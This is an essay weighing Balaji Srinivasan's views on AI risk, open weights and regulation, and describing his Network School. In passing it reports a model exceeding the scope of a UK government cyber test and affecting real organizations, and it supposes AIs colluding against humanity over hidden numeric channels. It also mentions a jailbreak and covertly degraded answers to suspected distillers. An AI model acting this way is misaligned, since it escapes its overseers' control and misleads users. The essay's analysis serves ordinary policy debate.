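AI models are still weak at choosing what to do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested judgement as well as coding by asking models to design new tests of AI. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from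 Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

So AI in late 2026 still works much better with a capable user. But an AI that needs a person's guidance to do good work, and is too weak to run a company, can still do things nobody asked for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a model that went beyond the scope of a British government test and affected real organizations.

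### Safe because it is weak

Most of Srinivasan's constraints describe what AI can't do yet, and outside evaluators agree with him that this is a large part of why it is safe today. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July 2026. They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", which means a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend.

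Their review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. After seeing some examples that were not public, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

Anthropic's case also depends on its models being weak. The first claim in its *Risk Report* (2026) is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and one limitation it lists is that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, this time from automating AI research. But it thought it plausible that they had already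 crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

This kind of safety case has to be made again for each stronger model, and nobody has a reliable way to do that. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on alignment tests because it has good aims or because its training taught it to pass them. Srinivasan's argument from constraints is therefore a much better reason to be calm about the AI of 2026 than about the AI of 2030.

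### Would a balance of power protect people?

If the constraints fade, Srinivasan still has his balance-of-power argument. "If everybody has 1, then nobody has an advantage on it," he told Labenz. Such a balance could protect people from a single AI that tried to take everything, if some other AIs were willing and able to stop it.

A balance of power protects its members, though, and may not protect anyone else. In the 1880s the European powers were roughly balanced and deeply suspicious of one another. They met in Berlin, agreed on rules for claiming African territory and divided most of the continent over the next thirty years. Their rivalry did very little to protect Africans. AIs with different aims might likewise lose less by making a deal that harms humanity than by fighting each other.

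Srinivasan's own argument about coordination is a reason to doubt that AIs would plot together. A group of n AIs with separate interests would also have 2^n possible combinations of winners and losers, and each AI might gain by exposing the others' plot. But copies of one model might cooperate more like the fingers of one hand than like employees. Labenz also pointed out that engineers can connect two models with a small adapter that passes information between them as long lists of numbers instead of words. If AIs worked together this way, people would struggle to tell cooperation from conspiracy.

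People could lose control even if the AIs never colluded and each did as it was told. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that societies serve people partly because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AIs did most of the work, most of that money would no longer go to workers, and firms would have less reason to make what ordinary people want.

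Competition drives the process. A company that has a person check every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps slow human officials falls behind its rivals. Each step can look sensible and even make people richer for a while. Eventually, though, AI firms might outbid people for land and energy, a version of Labenz's habitat loss in which people are priced out. More polytheism makes this worse, because each additional rival gives companies and countries another reason not to slow down.

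The farming comparison doesn't settle the matter. Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to harder ones, while AI may compete with them at nearly all mental work. Srinivasan also finds it reassuring that people are unreliable at carrying out orders, but armies and companies have strong reasons to replace them with more reliable machines. Kulveit and colleagues warn that even a dictator has to worry that soldiers and police officers will refuse an order, while a government with automated forces wouldn't.

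There are good objections to this scenario. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such accounts and points out that they all assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. Voters who were losing their incomes might interrupt that advance. People also don't always lose their influence when they stop working. Pensioners produce little but still do well in most democracies, though perhaps partly because younger people expect to grow old themselves.

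Oil states are a closer comparison, because their governments can live on oil money instead of taxes. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that governments listen less to citizens whose taxes they don't need. Norway is an exception, because it was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its citizens kept control of both the money and the government. That suggests people could keep control of an AI economy if they secured ownership and political rights while employers and governments still needed them.

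## What does he want done about AI, and what does Network School teach?

Srinivasan would not rely on the US government to secure people's ownership and political rights in an AI economy. He told Cognitive Revolution in 2023 that the people running the American government "don't care about AI safety. What they care about is AI control." He wanted no legal limits on computing power and as many open-weight models as possible. In a post that November, according to a reader's summary on Uncharted Territories, he argued that the best way to make AGI safe was to have several open-source AGIs that compete and cooperate with one another.

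### A "software FDA"

His immediate target was President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, which set a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations for training a model. Srinivasan compared this to the remark, wrongly attributed to Bill Gates, that 640 kilobytes of memory should be enough for everyone. He expected the threshold to grow into a "software FDA", a reference to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve new drugs before companies can sell them in the United States. Donald Trump's advisers had considered Srinivasan to run the agency in early 2017.

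The order asked for much less than that. A company training a model above the threshold had to tell the Commerce Department about the training run, its protection of the weights and the results of its safety tests. It didn't need permission to train the model or release it. Few companies could even reach the threshold at the time. Suppose a company had 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second, and ran them at 40% of full speed. Training would take

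10^26 / (10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds,

or about 290 days.

Srinivasan knew the threshold was high, but he answered that the first federal income tax had also applied only to the very rich. Less than 1% of Americans paid the tax in 1913, and most workers did by the end of the Second World War. He said a slippery slope isn't a fallacy because "it's literally how things work". The order could have expanded in a similar way, since it directed the Commerce Secretary to update the threshold regularly and already set a much lower one, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Even a fixed threshold would have applied to more companies every year as chips got cheaper.

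But the income tax spread because the government needed money for two world wars. Nothing comparable happened to the AI threshold, and Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

Srinivasan also thought cheap AI threatened doctors, lawyers and journalists, who form much of what he calls blue America, the Democratic-leaning part of the country. He expected their professional bodies to lobby for protective regulation, with AI safety campaigners serving as their "useful idiots". He feared a repeat of nuclear energy, where in his view rules made out of fear in the 1970s left the country with nuclear bombs but without cheap electricity. San Francisco would then, he thought, become the Xerox PARC of AI. Xerox PARC was the laboratory that developed much of the modern personal computer, but other companies profited from it.

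Whether officials want safety or control is hard to test, because an official who sincerely wanted safety would also need some control. Srinivasan relied on the government's record, saying it had risked war with Russia, had probably helped to fund the research that caused covid, and had punished nobody for either. He concluded that it doesn't care about anyone's safety, which goes too far. Federal regulators have to certify every new type of airliner, and no American passenger airline had a major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025. But the same regulators let Boeing do much of its own checking on the 737 Max, and two of those planes crashed abroad, killing 346 people. Agencies can evidently do this work well or badly, so much depends on how a particular agency would regulate AI.

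### The withdrawal of June 2026

In June 2026 a Republican administration imposed the kind of control over AI that Srinivasan had feared. On 12 June Amazon alerted senior White House officials to a jailbreak, or way around the safeguards, in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. The White House responded by putting Fable and Mythos, the less restricted version of the same model, under export controls, a legal tool much older than today's AI.

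The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Americans could still use them in theory, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables and Hard Truths About AI Governance* describes the practical effect as a blanket ban. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July. The government later restricted access to OpenAI's new models too, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026). Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as de facto licensing.

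That is fairly close to a software FDA, except that a drug company knows what evidence the FDA wants. But officials took the most capable models in the world off the market almost at once, which is hard to reconcile with Srinivasan's picture of a state too weak to regulate anything. He had said that people who expected Washington to stop AI were "praying to a dead god", and he compared this to asking the Soviet Union in 1989 to regulate the internet.

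Another of his 2023 forecasts, that blue America would choke AI within its own shrinking territory and so have "more power over fewer people", was more accurate. The party was wrong, but the rest describes June quite well. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that an export control works only on something that exists in one place. In the week of the ban, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.7-Code under a permissive licence, and its rival Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 days later. Transformer considers both comparable to the banned models. An American competitor, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, was also close. In a simulated cyberattack run by Britain's AI Security Institute, it succeeded in two of ten attempts and an earlier version of Mythos succeeded in three, a difference that could easily be luck.

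Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) likewise assumed that other leading models were no more than a few months behind. Restricting one company can therefore gain a few months. Anthropic had already given some critical infrastructure companies access to Mythos through a coalition called Glasswing. A short delay may help a lot if such companies use it to find and repair their own weaknesses, but without repairs it only inconveniences customers.

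Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) reported that the ban had made potential customers, especially in Europe, doubt whether they should rely on American models for anything essential, and that more American companies were discussing open-source ones. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a letter to readers of DeepLearning.AI, blamed Anthropic as well as the government. Anthropic had at first made Fable give weaker answers to users suspected of distillation, which means training another model on Fable's output, without telling them. It apologized and made the restriction visible the day before the ban. A hospital that holds a copy of an open model's weights doesn't have to worry about a government ban or a developer's hidden restrictions. This is the best argument for Srinivasan's position, and it holds even if every official involved was sincerely worried about safety.

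Srinivasan also questioned whether Washington could bind rival powers. He said in 2023 that a policy means nothing where other people have "guys with guns" who refuse to enforce it. He also thought Washington was contradicting itself by blocking chip sales to keep ahead of China while slowing its own companies down. But rivals sometimes agree to bind themselves. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The United States and the Soviet Union then drafted a treaty against their spread, and by 2023 nine countries had them. Model weights are far easier to copy than enriched uranium, so an AI treaty would probably have to cover the large chip clusters that train models rather than the weights.

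In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. Parekh recounts that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had opposed the idea two days earlier. The laboratories wanted the government to make a slowdown binding on everyone, but neither Washington nor Beijing took up the proposal at first. Officials who cared only about control would presumably have accepted it immediately. But established companies often welcome rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow, so Srinivasan could reasonably suspect the laboratories' motives. He appears to have said little in public about either the June withdrawal or the September proposal. His April interview with a16z was about verification.

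### If everybody has one

Srinivasan argues that nobody has an advantage if everybody has a powerful AI, and this balance-of-power argument also led him to say that "proliferation is good". Labenz compared this to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it. If a few government laboratories did this research badly and one of them had a leak, he argued, nobody would conclude that every home in the world should get its own kit in the hope that people would discover something interesting.

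Srinivasan accepted the logic. He said that one option being bad doesn't make the opposite good, and that people might have to go to option G to find a good one. He could imagine a competent government striking the right balance on AI, but not this government. He compared this to his experience as an investor, where he hears ten founders give the same pitch for a social network, but only one is building Facebook and the rest are building Friendster, an early network that failed.

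That is a good reason to distrust a particular regulator, but it leaves open what should be done about the kits. If one person in a hundred million would deliberately release a disease, giving everyone a kit would give one to eighty such people. Having kits of their own wouldn't protect everyone else, because a disease can spread in days and a vaccine takes months. Srinivasan says "we know how to deal with" terrorist cells, but that depends on police forces and intelligence agencies, which belong to the governments he calls failures.

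Computer security is a more favourable case for him, since defenders can use the same AI as attackers to find flaws first. But equal tools don't guarantee equal results, because an attacker needs only one unrepaired computer. If a hospital has 500 computers, and each independently has a 99% chance of being repaired before an attacker tries it, the chance that all of them are safe is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%.

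Attacks did increase in 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models, so criminals can use a model even when its weights are secret. The agency said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. So far this looks more like an expensive nuisance than a catastrophe, mostly for organizations with poor security.

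Some developers of open models have begun to hold back dangerous abilities without being ordered to by the US government. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still more than twice its predecessor's 33%. Anyone who downloads the weights can also train the model on the removed material.

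Labenz didn't oppose open weights in 2023. He thought most safety researchers would agree that Meta's release of Llama 2 had helped them by letting them study its inner workings. He worried about later and much stronger models, whose effects nobody could predict. When he and Srinivasan were discussing how cheaply a small team could connect existing models, Labenz remarked that proliferation would be hard to contain. Srinivasan said, "Which is good," and Labenz answered, "As long as it doesn't get out of control."

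Their disagreement is largely about whether a mistake can be undone. Anthropic could withdraw Fable in June and restore it in July, but Moonshot can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied. A developer that waits too long to publish loses some months of useful research and competition, while one that publishes too early may have no remedy. The risk of a permanent mistake justifies testing each stronger model before publishing its weights, which is more caution than Srinivasan's slogan allows for. It doesn't justify keeping today's models closed, since the damage has been limited and the benefits are real.

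### Network School

Srinivasan's answer to a bad government is to build a community somewhere else, and Network School is his first attempt. "If you're really serious about technology, you need your own sovereignty," he told Labenz. In the founding announcement, *The Network School*, he said that its purpose was to promote "peace, trade, internationalism, and technology" and to train people to inspire communities as well as lead companies. It opened in September 2024 in a hotel in Forest City, a mostly empty Chinese-built development in Malaysia. The 90-day pilot had 128 participants by Srinivasan's count, according to CTech's *Balaji Srinivasan wanted a network state. He found the limits of sovereignty* (2026), and a year-long programme followed in 2025. Ang (2026) reports in *Booted from Malaysia, tech guru Balaji Srinivasan finds a new patron* that investigators looked into online allegations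 that Israelis had entered the country on second passports to attend. They found no misuse of travel documents, but on 21 July 2026 the city council revoked the school's business licence for breaching its conditions. The next day Srinivasan signed an agreement with Kazakhstan, and the school now occupies a floor of Astana Hub, a technology centre in the Kazakh capital.

In the announcement, Srinivasan said he planned to teach people how to found technology communities, with AI as one subject alongside crypto, social media, history, politics and filmmaking. Students would solve a problem each day and receive a credential on a blockchain. They could earn it by, for example, posting something that showed they understood a new AI tool. He also planned daily prizes of $1,000 for work such as open-source projects and AI content.

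He said the school was for people who understood that Bitcoin succeeds the Federal Reserve and that "AI can deliver better opinions than any Delaware magistrate". Delaware's courts settle many of the disputes between American companies and their shareholders. He added that applicants would be less suitable the more they respected established institutions. In the announcement, he didn't ask applicants for any view on AI doom or polytheistic AI. The line about Delaware is in some tension with his later argument that a person has to check what AI produces, since only an expert can check a legal opinion.

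The Network School classes on record are practical. *The State of AI* was to cover the science behind AI agents and how to evaluate an automation business. *Technical-Adjacent AI* introduced non-technical founders to the parts of an AI system so they could talk to their engineers, and ended with questions and office hours. Three people had signed up on the event page. Neither listing has a date or a syllabus.

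Much of the rest of the programme was for people starting companies. During the Malaysian period, Network School advertised itself to "tech founders, AI creators, remote workers, and digital nomads". It offered lectures by founders, an AI film contest and $100,000 fellowships for people who would spend a year on campus building a venture. Srinivasan also gave talks. Nsnodes' *Network School*, a guide by people who have lived and worked there, listed 27 events in summer 2026. Five were a "Lunch and Learn with Balaji", eighteen were church meetings or improv comedy sessions, and none had AI in its title. The list probably leaves out many of the workshops and hackathons that the guide mentions elsewhere.

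Network School has no documented class on AI risk. Its site also hosts Srinivasan's podcast, and judging by titles and descriptions, three of the 35 episodes listed there are mainly about AI. They cover making AI accessible through smaller models, payments between AI agents, and AI coding tools. Members could still have heard other opinions. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, who wrote in 2023 that he takes the risk of extinction from AI seriously, has appeared on the podcast and at Srinivasan's conference. According to their descriptions, though, his episodes are about Ethereum, new countries and self-improvement.

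Participants' accounts add little. The testimonials the school chose for its current home page praise the gym, the friendships and the Kazakh government. One member launched a start-up and improved her English, and another rides horses and reads Marcus Aurelius. Journalists have had trouble finding out more. In *No Country for Tech Bros* (2026), Venis reports that he flew from New York to Singapore for Srinivasan's conference, hoping to visit the school, but a contact inside told him he would not get in.

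The surviving evidence is of short courses on using AI and making money from it, which someone who feared AI doom could also have taught. It would therefore be a guess to say that Network School teaches its founder's case against AI doom. It's reasonable to guess that he makes the case there informally, and a community that selects for techno-optimism may not challenge him much.

His views show more clearly in how the school tests people. Applicants for the fellowship had to sit a supervised exam in person, and Nsnodes advertised a job for a data scientist to design "AI-resistant applications". In Astana, supervised testing has become the main offer. Candidates take an exam online, travel to the campus for a version supervised in person, and get help finding remote work if they do well. This would be useful to employers who can no longer trust a polished application.
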